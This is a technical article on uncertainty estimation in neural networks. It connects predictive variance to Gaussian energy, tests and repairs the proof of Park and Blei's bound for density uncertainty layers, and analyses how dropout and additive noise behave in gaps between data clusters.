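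The distance d in the Mahalanobis method is given by d² = (x − m)ᵀC⁻¹(x − m), where m and C are the mean and covariance of the data, so E = ½d² when the mean is zero. The point (1, −1) has d = 4.47, the number of standard deviations found above. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) relies on the same correspondence between low likelihood and large distance to find anomalous sentences, using a Gaussian fitted to the activations at each layer of the language model BERT.

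### What the equality requires

The output must be linear in the weights, but it can be nonlinear in the original measurements. If x is replaced by any fixed list of features computed from it, the variance is an energy of those features. For a network whose weights enter nonlinearly, the quadratic form is only an approximation. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, replace x with the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights.

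The posterior must also have a full covariance matrix. A common shortcut in larger models is to treat the weights as independent. In the example with 100 training inputs, the usual variational fit of this kind gives each weight a variance of 0.01 and both points a predictive variance of 0.02. That is nearly twice the correct value for the familiar point and a tenth of the correct value for the unfamiliar one. Dropout on the two features would also fail to separate the points, since its variance contains only the squares of the features.

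The training inputs must determine the precision matrix. Adding independent noise of variance s² to each weight instead would give a variance of s²‖x‖², which measures only the distance from the origin. The prior contributes a term of the same form, which dominates in directions the training inputs don't cover. For example, if a feature is zero in every training input, a value of 1 in that feature adds 1/α to the variance, no matter how many training inputs there are.

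Finally, the noise variance must be known and the same for every training input. If β is constant but unknown, this matters little, because estimating it mainly rescales all the variances together. But if the noise differs between inputs, the precision matrix becomes Λ = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ + αI. An input with four times the noise variance then gets a quarter of the weight, so the energy is computed from a reweighted training set.

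### The weighted density in classification

Classification leads to such a reweighting even with clean data. Logistic regression gives class A the probability σ(wᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its posterior is not Gaussian, but the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred at the most probable weights ŵ, whose precision is the curvature of the negative log posterior at that point. Each training input contributes its own curvature, which gives

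Λ = Σᵢ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + αI, with σᵢ = σ(ŵᵀxᵢ).

The variance of the score wᵀx is still xᵀΛ⁻¹x, which is a Gaussian energy up to a constant factor. But the weight σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) is 0.25 for an input that the classifier gives a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 for one that it classifies with 99 per cent confidence. The energy therefore describes a distribution in which this weighting has made confidently classified inputs rare.

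The distortion can be large. In one example, 200 training inputs are divided equally among (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). All those at (3, 0) belong to class A, all those at (−3, 0) belong to class B, and each of the other two groups is split evenly between the classes. The unweighted energy is 1 at all four points, as it should be, since they are equally common. With α = 1, the fitted weights are (1.72, 0), and the classifier gives (3, 0) a probability of 0.994 for class A. The variance of the score is 1.47 at (3, 0) and 0.04 at (0, 3), a ratio of 37.

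This is reasonable as a statement about the weights, because once the classifier is nearly certain about the inputs at (3, 0), their labels provide little information about whether w₁ should be 1.7 or 3. But it is misleading as a sign of unfamiliarity, since a quarter of the training set is at exactly (3, 0). The one advantage Park and Blei see in the weighting is that it concentrates a simple density model on the most informative inputs. They still deliberately depart from the Laplace posterior for classifiers and use the unweighted energy, as they do for regression, because the weighted version can give "an unfaithful estimate of the input density".

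### A bowl centred at zero

Even the unweighted energy can be a poor guide to density because of its shape. E is zero at the origin, and doubling x quadruples E(x). E is also convex, so in a gap between two training inputs it never exceeds the larger of its values at those inputs.

Park and Blei's test problem has a gap like the one between the clusters at −3 and +3. They draw training inputs uniformly from [−4, −2] and [2, 4]. The mean square of the inputs is 9.33, so the energy is E(x) = x²/18.7, which is again lowest in the middle of the gap.

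The small variance in the gap is correct under linear regression's own assumptions. A straight line through the origin predicts zero at x = 0 whatever its slope, so the prediction there has no uncertainty. Hoaglin and Welsch mention this point as an example of zero leverage. If the model also includes a constant, the variance is lowest at the mean of the inputs, which in this problem is also in the gap. The small variance is justified only if the true relation is a line, but Park and Blei generated their outcomes from x³.

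The energy also depends on the training data only through its second moments, the averages of squares and products. Suppose that 95 per cent of training inputs are evenly divided between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the rest are evenly divided between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, as in the example of height and arm span, so (1, −1) again has energy 10, even though one training input in 40 is exactly at that point. *How is BERT surprised?* defends the Gaussian as the distribution that makes the fewest assumptions for a given mean and covariance. That is a good reason to choose a Gaussian when nothing else is known, but the data may still not be Gaussian.

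Different features can remove the problem with the gap. If the regression uses the constant 1 and x² in place of x, the energy is still a bowl in terms of those features, but no longer in terms of x:

| Input x | Energy with feature x | Energy with features 1 and x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (middle of the gap) | 0 | 4.10 |
| 2 (inner edge of a cluster) | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| 3 (middle of a cluster) | 0.48 | 0.50 |
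| 4 (outer edge of a cluster) | 0.86 | 2.34 |

The energy in the gap is now higher than at any training input. In training, x² ranges from 4 to 16, so 0 lies outside that range.

With enough features of the right kind, energy can depend only on the density of the training inputs. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, study kernel regression, which is linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features. They prove that, for one broad class of kernels, leverage at a point with density p becomes proportional to a negative power of p as the regularisation, which plays the role of the prior, goes to zero. For a one-dimensional input and the simplest kernel in the class, the power is −½, so leverage doubles when the density falls to a quarter. With a finite training set, too little regularisation makes the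 estimate reflect only where the individual training points are. Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that their result fails for the widely used Gaussian kernel, and in their simulations a jump in the density also disturbed the estimate some distance away.

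## Can the variance of a deep network be bounded by the energy of its hidden activations?

In linear regression, the features are fixed in advance, and the variance due to the weights is an exact multiple of the features' energy. A deep network learns its features, and noise can enter at every layer. Park and Blei design a layer whose own noise is proportional to the energy of its input. They claim that the output variance of a network of such layers is at least a constant multiple of the total energy of all the layers. Their proof has a gap. Adding a condition on the energies closes it, but the resulting constant can shrink exponentially with depth.

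### The density uncertainty layer

Applied to a layer with input h, the density uncertainty criterion requires each output to have variance γE(h) for some positive γ. Random weights with mean w and covariance (γ/2)Σ⁻¹ would achieve this, as in regression, but every output unit would then need a full vector of correlated random weights on each pass. Park and Blei instead add noise of the right size directly to the output:

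f(h) = w·h + ε√E(h) + η.

Here ε and η are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variances γ and τ. For a given h, √E(h) is constant, so the variance of the output is γE(h) + τ, the same form as in linear regression. Without η, the output for a single input has the same distribution as it would with the random weights.

The two correlated features from the regression example show the effect. Their energy is 0.53 at the common point (1, 1) and 10 at the rare point (1, −1). With weights (1, 3), γ = 0.1 and no η, the layer's output has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.23 at the common point, and mean −2 and standard deviation 1 at the rare one.

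### Fitting the energies

The hidden activations change throughout training, so the network has to learn its energy models alongside its weights. lightning-uq-box's *Density Uncertainty Layer*, a tutorial for an open-source library, presents an implementation based on Park and Blei's published code. According to the library's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.density_uncertainty*, the training loss has three parts:

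- the ordinary prediction error;
- minus 0.01 times the log-likelihood of the activations under the energy models, summed over the layers;
- a penalty for noise distributions that differ from a chosen prior (their Kullback–Leibler divergence from it).

The user can leave out the penalty for the first few rounds of training, which gives the energy models time to settle.

Without the log-likelihood, a network could lower its noise by setting every energy to zero. For a Gaussian energy, the log-likelihood equals ½ log det Σ⁻¹ − E(h), plus a constant. Shrinking Σ⁻¹ lowers both the energy and the determinant, so the log-likelihood is highest when Σ matches the training activations.

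By default, Park and Blei store the precision matrix in LDL form, as a product TSTᵀ. T is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, and S is diagonal with positive entries. (The name comes from the letters usually given to these matrices.) The determinant is then the product of the entries of S, and the energy is a weighted sum of squares. For the two correlated features,

E(h) = ½[5.26(h₁ − 0.9h₂)² + h₂²].

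The first square measures how far h₁ departs from 0.9h₂, its best linear prediction from h₂. At (1, −1), it contributes 9.5 of the total energy of 10.

For a layer with D inputs, the LDL form needs D(D + 1)/2 numbers. With D = 640 that is 205,120, about half the number of weights in a layer that also has 640 outputs. A mixture of rank-1 Gaussians can use fewer, because each component has a vector of D numbers instead of a full matrix. Park and Blei found that setting the number of components to 1.25 per cent of the layer's width was enough to match the full form on their image benchmarks. For a width of 640 that means eight components, whose vectors contain 5,120 numbers in total.

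### What Proposition 1 claims

A single density uncertainty layer satisfies the criterion by construction, apart from η. Park and Blei's Proposition 1 concerns a residual network, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it:

aₗ₊₁ = aₗ + fₗ(hₗ), with hₗ = φ(aₗ).

The path that carries aₗ forward unchanged is called a skip connection. The input counts as h₁, there are L layers, and a_{L+1} is the output. D is now the width of every hidden layer. The proposition makes three assumptions:

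- For every unit and every h, the variance of the layer's output is between αEₗ(h) and βEₗ(h). (These α and β are not the precisions from linear regression.)
- The squared length of each unit's weight vector, a row of the weight matrix, is at most M.
- The activation function φ is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1, as ReLU is.

The conclusion is that a positive constant C exists such that, for every output unit,

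Var[a_{L+1} | x] ≥ C·𝔼[E₁(x) + E₂(h₂) + … + E_L(h_L)].

𝔼 stands for the average over the noise, which is needed because the hidden activations are random. If an activation h has mean 2 and variance 1, and its energy is h²/8, the average energy is (4 + 1)/8 = 0.625, while the energy of the mean is 4/8 = 0.5. Noise from earlier layers therefore raises the average energy of later ones.

Summing the energies means multiplying the layers' fitted densities, which would give a joint density if the layers were independent. But each layer's activations are computed from those of the layer before, so the sum may count the same anomaly several times. Using several layers is still useful because hidden features can give high energy to an input in a gap between two clusters, as x² did in the regression example. Park and Blei therefore keep each energy model simple and expect the network's depth to supply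 the complexity.

The proposition does not cover every network they tested. Their regression experiments use multilayer perceptrons, which have no skip connections. In standard residual networks for images, each skip connection passes over two layers, not one.

### The proof

The appendix proves the proposition in six steps, by induction on the number of layers. Below, a_L, f_L and a_{L+1} refer to a single unit, and V_L is the largest variance of any unit of a_L.

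1. The output is a sum, so Var[a_{L+1}] = Var[a_L] + Var[f_L] + 2Cov[a_L, f_L].

2. The law of total variance splits the middle term into 𝔼[Var(f_L | h_L)], the noise that layer L adds, and Var(𝔼[f_L | h_L]), the earlier noise that its weights pass on.

3. By the first assumption, the noise that layer L adds is between α𝔼[E_L] and β𝔼[E_L].

4. The noise that it passes on is the variance of w·h_L. This is at least zero and at most M times the summed variances of the D activations. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot increase a variance, so each of those is at most V_L, and the whole is at most MD·V_L.

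5. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. Fresh noise in layer L is independent of a_L, so only the passed-on part matters, and |Cov[a_L, f_L]| ≤ √(MD)·V_L.

6. Suppose that the variance of every unit of a_L is between C_L and C′_L times the expected energy of the earlier layers. After the first layer this is true with the constants α and β. Park and Blei then combine the previous steps and conclude that the lower bound also holds for a_{L+1}, with some positive constant.

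### The sign of the covariance

The first five steps are correct, but the sixth does not follow from them. Step 5 limits the size of the covariance but not its sign, and a negative covariance lowers the variance of the sum. Suppose the skip connection carries a value with variance 1 and the layer adds −0.5 times that value. The covariance is −0.5, so the variance of the sum falls to 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25. Layers can easily learn weights like this, for example to correct a value that earlier layers made too large.

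The test of the proof that follows, the counterexample and the repair are our own working, not Park and Blei's, and have had no peer review. Putting the printed bounds together in the worst case gives

Var[a_{L+1}] ≥ Var[a_L] + α𝔼[E_L] − 2√(MD)·V_L.

When the energy of layer L is close to zero, the right-hand side for the unit whose Var[a_L] equals V_L is (1 − 2√(MD))V_L. This is positive only if 2√(MD) is below 1. With D = 50, every unit's weight vector must have a length below about 0.07. Common initialisation methods give these vectors lengths between about 0.6 and 1.4 at any width.

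Satisfying this limit may not be enough in a deeper network, because a stricter limit applies to units with less variance than V_L. If α = β, D = 50 and the lengths are 0.05, the lower constant falls from α to 0.29α at the second layer, while the upper constant rises to 1.83α. At the third layer, the subtracted term is 0.71 × 1.83α ≈ 1.30α. This exceeds 0.29α, so the lower bound becomes negative.

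Park and Blei do not seem to have published a correction. The conference proceedings listed no erratum for their paper in March 2026, and Park's website listed the paper but no correction in February 2026.

### A network with energy and no variance

A network with two layers of two units shows that the three assumptions are not sufficient. The input is x = 1, and its energy is E₁ = ½x² = 0.5. The first layer has weights −1 and 1, so its outputs have means (−1, 1). Each output receives independent noise of variance 0.05, which is 0.1 times the energy. The noise is uniform, so no draw exceeds 0.39 in size.

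The first output is therefore always negative and the second always positive. ReLU sets the first to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The energy of the second layer is ½h₁², which is zero on every pass, so this layer adds no noise. Its second unit has weights (0, −1), so it computes −h₂. The skip connection carries the same value with the opposite sign, and the two cancel:

a₂ − h₂ = 0.

This unit's output variance is exactly zero, while the total energy is 0.5. Every assumption holds, with α = β = 0.1 and M = 1, so no positive C can satisfy the proposition.

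This example uses uniform noise, whereas density uncertainty layers use Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, a unit occasionally crosses zero, and the output variance rises to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Biases that move the first-layer means further from zero would make the output variance arbitrarily small.

A better objection is that ½h₁² is not the energy of a proper Gaussian. It does not rise in the direction of h₂, so exp(−E) has an infinite integral and no density corresponds to it. Training with the log-likelihood would never converge to it, because the determinant of the precision matrix is zero. But a proper energy can be close to it. With ½(h₁² + 0.01h₂²), which would suit training activations of h₂ with a mean square of 100, the output variance is about 0.0005, or a thousandth of the total energy. Dividing the coefficient of h₂² by ten also divides the variance by ten.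 Any valid C must therefore depend on how slowly the energy can rise, which none of the three assumptions limits.

### A condition that repairs the proof

Suppose that for some positive λ every energy satisfies

E(h) ≥ (λ/2)‖h‖².

For a Gaussian energy, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the precision matrix, or one divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ. This λ is positive for any proper Gaussian. The condition also holds for a mixture whose components are all centred at zero, if λ is the smallest eigenvalue among all the components' precision matrices and the energy is measured from its value at zero.

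The repair works because cancelling the variance on the skip connection requires activations of a certain size. Under the new condition, those activations have energy, which adds new noise.

In symbols, let A be the value of a unit of a_L and let B = w·h_L be the average change that layer L makes to it. Let N be the fresh noise variance of the layer, averaged over h_L. The law of total variance gives

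Var[a_{L+1}] = Var[A + B] + N.

Since A is the difference between A + B and B, Var[A] ≤ 2Var[A + B] + 2Var[B]. The limit on the weights and the new condition bound the last term:

Var[B] ≤ M𝔼[‖h_L‖²] ≤ (2M/λ)𝔼[E_L] ≤ (2M/(αλ))N.

Therefore

Var[a_L] ≤ κ·Var[a_{L+1}], with κ = max(2, 4M/(αλ)).

One layer can thus reduce the variance by a factor of κ at most. Right after layer ℓ, the variance is at least α𝔼[Eₗ], because the layer has just added that much noise. The L − ℓ layers that remain can divide this by κ at most L − ℓ times. Averaging the resulting bounds over all L layers proves the conclusion of Proposition 1 with

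C = (α/L)κ^−(L−1).

The limit M on the weights is still necessary. Without it, an activation function that divided its argument by 100, followed by a weight of −100, could cancel the skip connection with activations of only a ten-thousandth of the energy. The repaired proof does not use the Lipschitz condition or the upper limit β.

### How the constant depends on depth

With this formula κ is never below 2. For a network of 14 layers, C is therefore at most about 9 × 10⁻⁶ times α. Two refinements improve the constant. The inequality for Var[A] remains true with the factors 1 + t and 1 + 1/t in place of 2 and 2, for any positive t, and choosing t = 2M/(αλ) gives κ = 1 + 2M/(αλ). Adding up the energies, each with its own power of κ, then gives

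C = α(κ − 1)/(κᴸ − 1).

For 14 layers and κ = 2, C is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times α. If the weights are small enough that κ is close to 1, C approaches α/L and no longer shrinks exponentially with depth.

Realistic values of κ may be far above 2. Consider 50 ReLU units whose weighted sums on the training inputs are independent and standard normal. Each activation has a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5. Because Σ measures spread from zero and all the means are positive, its largest eigenvalue is about 8.3, which makes λ about 0.12. In their experiments on standard regression datasets, Park and Blei start the noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so γ is 0.01. Taking α = 0.01 and M = 1 gives κ ≈ 1,660. In a residual network with three layers, C is then about 4 × 10⁻⁹. In their image networks, the noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.001, which makes α ten thousand times smaller and κ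 correspondingly larger. Training changes these values, and because α is the smallest γ of any unit in the network, the guarantee can become uninformative if the noise in a single unit shrinks to near zero.

A network one unit wide shows that the exponential loss can really happen and is not just the result of a wasteful proof. Its activation function is φ(a) = a, every energy is (λ/2)h², and every noise variance is α times the energy. The first weight is 0 and all later weights are −1. Each later layer then cancels the running total and replaces it with fresh noise, whose variance is αλ/2 times the mean square of the old total. If αλ/2 is 0.1, each additional layer divides the output variance by ten. With three layers, the ratio of output variance to total energy is 0.0090α, and the refined formula guarantees at least 0.0075α, so no proof from the same assumptions could improve the constant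 much in this case.

A trained network is unlikely to cancel its running total so thoroughly, and assuming a limit on negative covariance gives a much larger C. If the covariance is never negative, the variances accumulate from layer to layer, and C = α at any depth. If the correlation between a_L and w·h_L is never below −ρ, each layer preserves at least a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance, so C = α(1 − ρ²)^(L−1). For ρ = 0.5 and 14 layers, this is 0.024α, more than two thousand times the 9 × 10⁻⁶α above. These correlations are easy to estimate from repeated passes, but those measured on familiar inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones.

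### The last layer alone

One part of the proposition needs no repair. The formula Var[a_{L+1}] = Var[A + B] + N has a second term of at least α𝔼[E_L], so

Var[a_{L+1} | x] ≥ α·𝔼[E_L(h_L)].

This bound contains only the energy of the last layer's input, but its constant does not shrink with depth or width. It holds for any weights and any activation function, with or without skip connections. In the three-layer example with α = 0.01, the constant is more than a million times larger than the one for the total energy.

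The difference between the two bounds matters for inputs that have high energy in an early layer and low energy in the last one. In the counterexample, the input has an energy of 0.5 and the last hidden layer has an energy of zero, so the simpler bound correctly provides no guarantee. A detector based on the output variance can miss such an input even if every layer satisfies the criterion exactly. Measuring the energies of the early layers directly would avoid this problem and requires no bound on the variance.

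### The upper bound

An upper bound is implicit in the proof, although Park and Blei do not state it in their conclusion. For an upper bound the sign of the covariance doesn't matter, since the worst case is a large positive one. Adding the upper limits in steps 3 to 5 gives

V_{L+1} ≤ (1 + √(MD))²V_L + β𝔼[E_L],

and applying this from the first layer onwards gives, for every output unit,

Var[a_{L+1} | x] ≤ β(1 + √(MD))^(2(L−1)) · 𝔼[total energy].

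If η is absent, an input whose layers all have low energy therefore cannot have a large variance. This improves on the bound of Zhang and colleagues, which was the same for every input. But like theirs, the constant grows with depth because the proof allows every layer to amplify the noise as much as its weights permit.

Each bound needs a different set of assumptions:

| Assumption | Lower bound, last layer's energy | Lower bound, total energy | Upper bound, total energy |
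|---|---|---|---|
| Layer variance at least αE | needed | needed | – |
| Layer variance at most βE | – | – | needed |
| Squared weight lengths at most M | – | needed | needed |
| Activation function 1-Lipschitz | – | – | needed |
| Energy at least (λ/2)‖h‖² | – | needed | – |
| Skip connections | – | needed | – |

For the three-layer network with D = 50, M = 1 and α = β = 0.01, the upper constant is about 42 and the lower one about 4 × 10⁻⁹, a ratio of about ten billion. If the total energies of two inputs differ by less than this factor, the bounds do not determine which input has the higher variance. The variances in an actual network may follow the energies far more closely, but one would have to measure them to find out.

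### The effect of the constant noise

All of this assumes that a layer's variance is proportional to its energy, but the published layer also contains η, which adds the constant τ to the variance. In a single layer, this doesn't change how inputs rank by variance, but it brings the ratios between their variances closer to 1. With γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the two correlated points have variances of 0.55 and 1.5, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 19.

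In a deep network, η can also change the order. Noise that enters an early layer with constant variance passes through later layers whose response to it depends on the input, as the additive noise did in the small ReLU network. Two inputs with equal energies in every layer may therefore have different output variances.

The lower bounds still hold, because a variance of γE + τ is at least γE. The upper bound gains a constant term, so it stays above zero even when all the energies are zero. In the three-layer example this constant is about 4,300τ, so the guarantee against false alarms is useful only if τ is very small.

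Adding η does not make the original proposition true either. If the second layer of the counterexample includes η, the output variance is τ instead of zero. But the same cancellation occurs when the input is multiplied by any factor above 1, as long as the noise stays too small to switch a unit on or off. The total energy grows with the square of that factor while the variance stays at τ, so the ratio of variance to energy falls towards zero as the factor grows.

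## Do such bounds cover ordinary dropout and additive Gaussian noise?

Park and Blei designed their layer so that its noise is proportional to energy. Most users of Monte Carlo dropout have an ordinary network, whose noise was not designed around a density. In a single layer, the variance from dropout still lies between two fixed multiples of the Gaussian energy, but these multiples can be far apart. Additive noise of fixed size satisfies no such bound. In a network with hidden layers, the depth limits how the dropout variance can change from input to input, and training determines how it changes within those limits.

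### Dropout in one layer

The comparison of one layer's variance with its energy is our own working and has had no peer review. It starts from the dropout variance of a linear unit, (p/(1 − p)) Σⱼ wⱼ²hⱼ², which *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) derives in an appendix. In matrix form, the variance and the energy are

V(h) = hᵀAh and E(h) = hᵀBh,

where A is a diagonal matrix with the entries wⱼ²p/(1 − p), and B = ½Σ⁻¹.

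Doubling h quadruples both quantities, so the ratio V/E depends only on the direction of h. Its extreme values are the smallest and largest generalised eigenvalues of A and B. These are the numbers r for which

Ah = rBh

for some non-zero vector h. Multiplying both sides by hᵀ gives V = rE at that h. To check that no other direction has a more extreme ratio, write h = Σ^½u, where Σ^½ is the symmetric square root of Σ. The energy becomes ½‖u‖² and the ratio becomes uᵀ(2Σ^½AΣ^½)u/‖u‖². A ratio of this form always lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix in brackets, and these are the same numbers r. Therefore, for every h,

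r_min E(h) ≤ V(h) ≤ r_max E(h).

If Σ⁻¹ is positive definite and no weight is zero, r_min is positive, so dropout satisfies both a lower and an upper bound. If a weight is zero, the output does not depend on the corresponding activation. Raising that activation adds energy but no variance, so only the upper bound holds.

The two features with correlation 0.9 show how loose these bounds can be. With p = 0.5 and weights (1, 1), the dropout variance V is h₁² + h₂², which is 2 at both the common point (1, 1) and the rare point (1, −1). The energy E is 0.53 at the common point and 10 at the rare one, so the ratio V/E is 3.8 and 0.2 respectively. These ratios are the two generalised eigenvalues, so the bounds are 0.2E ≤ V ≤ 3.8E. They guarantee that one input has a higher variance than another only if its energy is more than 19 times as high.

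Dropout variance can also be higher for a familiar point than for a rare one. The point (1.1, 1.1) has an energy of only 0.64, but its dropout variance is 2.42, more than that of the rare point (1, −1). If familiar activations follow the fitted Gaussian, about 32 per cent of them have a higher dropout variance than (1, −1), but only about one in 22,000 has a higher energy.

As in the regression example, no choice of weights separates (1, 1) from (1, −1), because the dropout variance contains only squares. The same problem occurs when activations are never negative, as after a ReLU. With weights (1, 1), the point (√2, 0) also has a variance of 2, but its energy is 5.26, ten times that of (1, 1). The energy is high because one feature is large while the other, which usually accompanies it, is zero. The dropout variance adds a separate term for each feature and has no term for their combination.

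The variance is exactly proportional to the energy only if Σ is diagonal and each squared weight is inversely proportional to the mean square of its activation. Real layers are unlikely to meet this condition. Even the 50 independent ReLU units in the previous section don't meet it, because their means are positive. With equal weights, the largest ratio of variance to energy in that layer is about 24 times the smallest.

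Unequal weights widen the range. If a unit has 50 normally distributed weights, the smallest in magnitude is typically around a fiftieth of their standard deviation, so its square is around 1/2,500 of the average squared weight. A high activation that reaches the output only through that weight adds little variance, even if the activation is very improbable.

Dropout thus satisfies the first assumption of Park and Blei's Proposition 1, with α equal to the lowest r_min of any unit and β equal to the highest r_max. The bounds we derived for their network, including the one that uses only the energy of the last layer, therefore also hold when dropout acts on the input of each layer. In most layers, however, the constants in these bounds will be too far apart to rank inputs. The same argument covers multiplicative Gaussian noise.

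### Additive noise in one layer

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) gives the output variance of a linear unit as σ²‖w‖² when every feature has additive noise with variance σ². (It also gives the dropout variance, but prints it with an extra factor of ½ that is inconsistent with its later formulas.) The additive variance is the same for every input, while the energy ranges from zero to infinity.

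With additive Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 and weights (1, 1), the variance is always 0.5. At the point (t, −t), the energy is 10t², so the lower bound V ≥ cE requires c ≤ 0.05/t². That limit is 0.05 at t = 1 and 0.0005 at t = 10, and no positive c works for every t. The upper bound V ≤ CE fails at h = 0, where the energy is zero but the variance is still 0.5.

If the activations are confined to a bounded region, a lower bound holds trivially. For example, c = 0.05 works for activations with energy up to 10. But this bound follows only from the limit on the energy and doesn't help rank inputs.

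Adding layers does not restore the lower bound. In a deep network with additive noise, the variance depends on the input, but the upper limit from noise sizes and weight norms is still the same for every input. If the inputs are unbounded, an input far enough from the training data can have arbitrarily high energy while its variance stays below that limit. The density uncertainty layer avoids this because it multiplies its additive noise by √E.

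### Variance in a gap between clusters

The bounds for dropout concern the energy of the activations that the noise acts on, but users care about how the variance depends on the input. For networks with one hidden layer, there is a theorem about this dependence. It concerns in-between uncertainty, which means higher predictive variance in a gap between two clusters of training data than at the clusters themselves. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a common approximation to Bayesian inference lacks it. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) then proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some networks cannot have it, whatever their weights.

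Their Theorem 2 covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on those units but not on the inputs. The predictive variance of such a network is a convex function of the input x, so on the straight line between any two inputs, it never exceeds the larger of its values at those two inputs.

The proof takes only a few lines. The weighted sum of hidden unit i is aᵢ(x) = uᵢ·x + vᵢ, with fixed weights uᵢ and a fixed constant vᵢ. Only the dropout on the hidden units is random, so the formula for a linear unit gives

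V(x) = (p/(1 − p)) Σᵢ wᵢ²φ(aᵢ(x))².

For ReLU, φ(a)² is zero when a is negative and a² when a is positive, so it is convex in a. Since aᵢ(x) changes at a constant rate along any straight line, φ(aᵢ(x))² is also convex in x. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex, which completes the proof.

Suppose the training inputs form clusters around −3 and +3, and the standard deviation over passes is 0.1 at both points. Then the standard deviation is at most 0.1 everywhere between them. More training, a better optimiser or a different dropout rate can't change this. The proof works for any activation function whose square is convex. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so its square is not convex and the theorem does not cover tanh networks.

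The energy of the hidden activations is not subject to this limit. In the regression with features 1 and x², the energy was

E(x) = 4.10 − 0.772x² + 0.0414x⁴.

The negative middle term comes from the correlation between the two features and makes the energy high in the gap. Dropout on the same features, with p = 0.5, gives a variance of w₁² + w₂²x⁴. This variance has no negative term, so it is lowest at x = 0 for any non-zero w₂.

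Foong and colleagues trace the problem to the same cause. Dropout treats the output weights of different hidden units as independent, which removes the covariances that could be negative. An experiment in the workshop paper supports this explanation. They trained the input weights of a ReLU network in the ordinary way and then kept them fixed. The variance was convex when they treated the output weights as random and independent, but it rose in the gap when they instead ran Bayesian linear regression on the hidden activations with a full covariance matrix.

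The density uncertainty layer can also produce such a rise, because its energy contains the products of different activations. On their problem with a gap between −2 and 2, Park and Blei found that a two-layer network with these layers had high variance around zero. The methods they compared it with had variance there that was flat or close to zero.

### Gaussian weights and dropped-out inputs

Theorem 1 gives a weaker limit for a network with one hidden ReLU layer in which every weight has its own independent Gaussian distribution. Many methods for Bayesian neural networks use such a distribution, often called mean-field. The input weights are now random too, and the law of total variance adds a second term, which need not be convex. Foong and colleagues prove that an input r on the segment between p and q still satisfies

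V(r) ≤ V(p) + V(q)

in two cases. In one, the segment passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than p and q are. In the other, the segment crosses the plane on which one input feature is zero, at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are.

The proof bounds the variance of each hidden unit's activation separately. Along such a line, this variance grows with distance from the centre on at least one side, where it is also at least as large as at the mirror-image point. The variance at r therefore cannot exceed the variance at the endpoint on that side. That endpoint may differ between units, so the bound is the sum of the variances at p and q. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both points, it can reach at most about 0.14 at r, which is a very small increase for a region without data.

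Dropping inputs as well as hidden units makes the first layer random, and the variance is then no longer convex. But at the origin every input feature is already zero, so dropping features changes nothing. Foong and colleagues use this to show that the variance at the origin cannot exceed the largest variance at any set of points surrounding it. The origin matters because many users shift their data to have a mean of zero, which often puts the origin between clusters.

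Input dropout also imposes a limit at any depth. Foong and colleagues prove that if a network has a single input feature and its predictive variance is below ε² at two inputs, its mean outputs there differ by at most 2ε√(2/p), where p is the probability that dropout removes the feature. When the feature is removed, the network computes the same output for both inputs. If that output is close to both means, the means must be close to each other. For p = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, they can differ by at most 1.26, so a network that must predict 0 at one familiar input and 10 at another cannot have a low variance at both. The limit soon becomes weak for inputs that differ in many features, because dropout rarely removes all of those features at once.

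### What two hidden layers can represent

With a second hidden layer, the variance no longer has to be convex, provided the inputs are not dropped. By Theorem 3, a ReLU network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function at the same time, to within any tolerance, at every input in a closed and bounded set. This holds for any dropout rate between 0 and 1, and also for independent Gaussian weights.

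The construction for dropout uses a pair of units in the second hidden layer that compute the same value s(x). Their output weights are 1 and −1, so their contributions cancel on average. But dropout acts on each unit independently, and when it removes only one, the other's contribution remains. If the activations that dropout keeps are divided by 1 − p, the pair adds a variance of 2s(x)²p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, a variance of 4 in a gap requires s = 1.41 there, and a variance of 0.01 at the clusters requires s = 0.07. The first hidden layer can approximate any such function s, and it can average out its own dropout noise by using many copies of its units. The remaining units of the second layer produce the mean g in the same way, with their noise also averaged out over many copies.

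Within a bounded region, the target v could be the energy of the input under any continuous density model, so there is an ordinary dropout network whose variance closely follows that energy. But v could also be a function that is high at the training data and low everywhere else. Two hidden layers therefore make in-between uncertainty possible but no more likely than its opposite, and the architecture alone cannot guarantee a general bound in terms of input energy. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the usual training objective leads to a network with a useful variance.

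### What trained networks do

To test this, Foong and colleagues needed a reference for the variance that exact Bayesian inference would give, because low variance in a gap is sometimes correct, as it was in linear regression under that model's assumptions. For a network with one or two hidden layers, they could approximate this variance with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method of drawing samples from a posterior. For any depth, they could use a Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. As a Bayesian network becomes wider, its predictions approach those of a particular Gaussian process, whose predictions they could compute exactly.

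The training data formed two clusters on a plane, around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). In a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process agreed almost perfectly, and both gave a much larger variance between the clusters than at them. Monte Carlo dropout gave about the same variance between the clusters as near the data. Exact inference in the same model would give the larger variance, so dropout's low variance between the clusters was a fault of the approximation.

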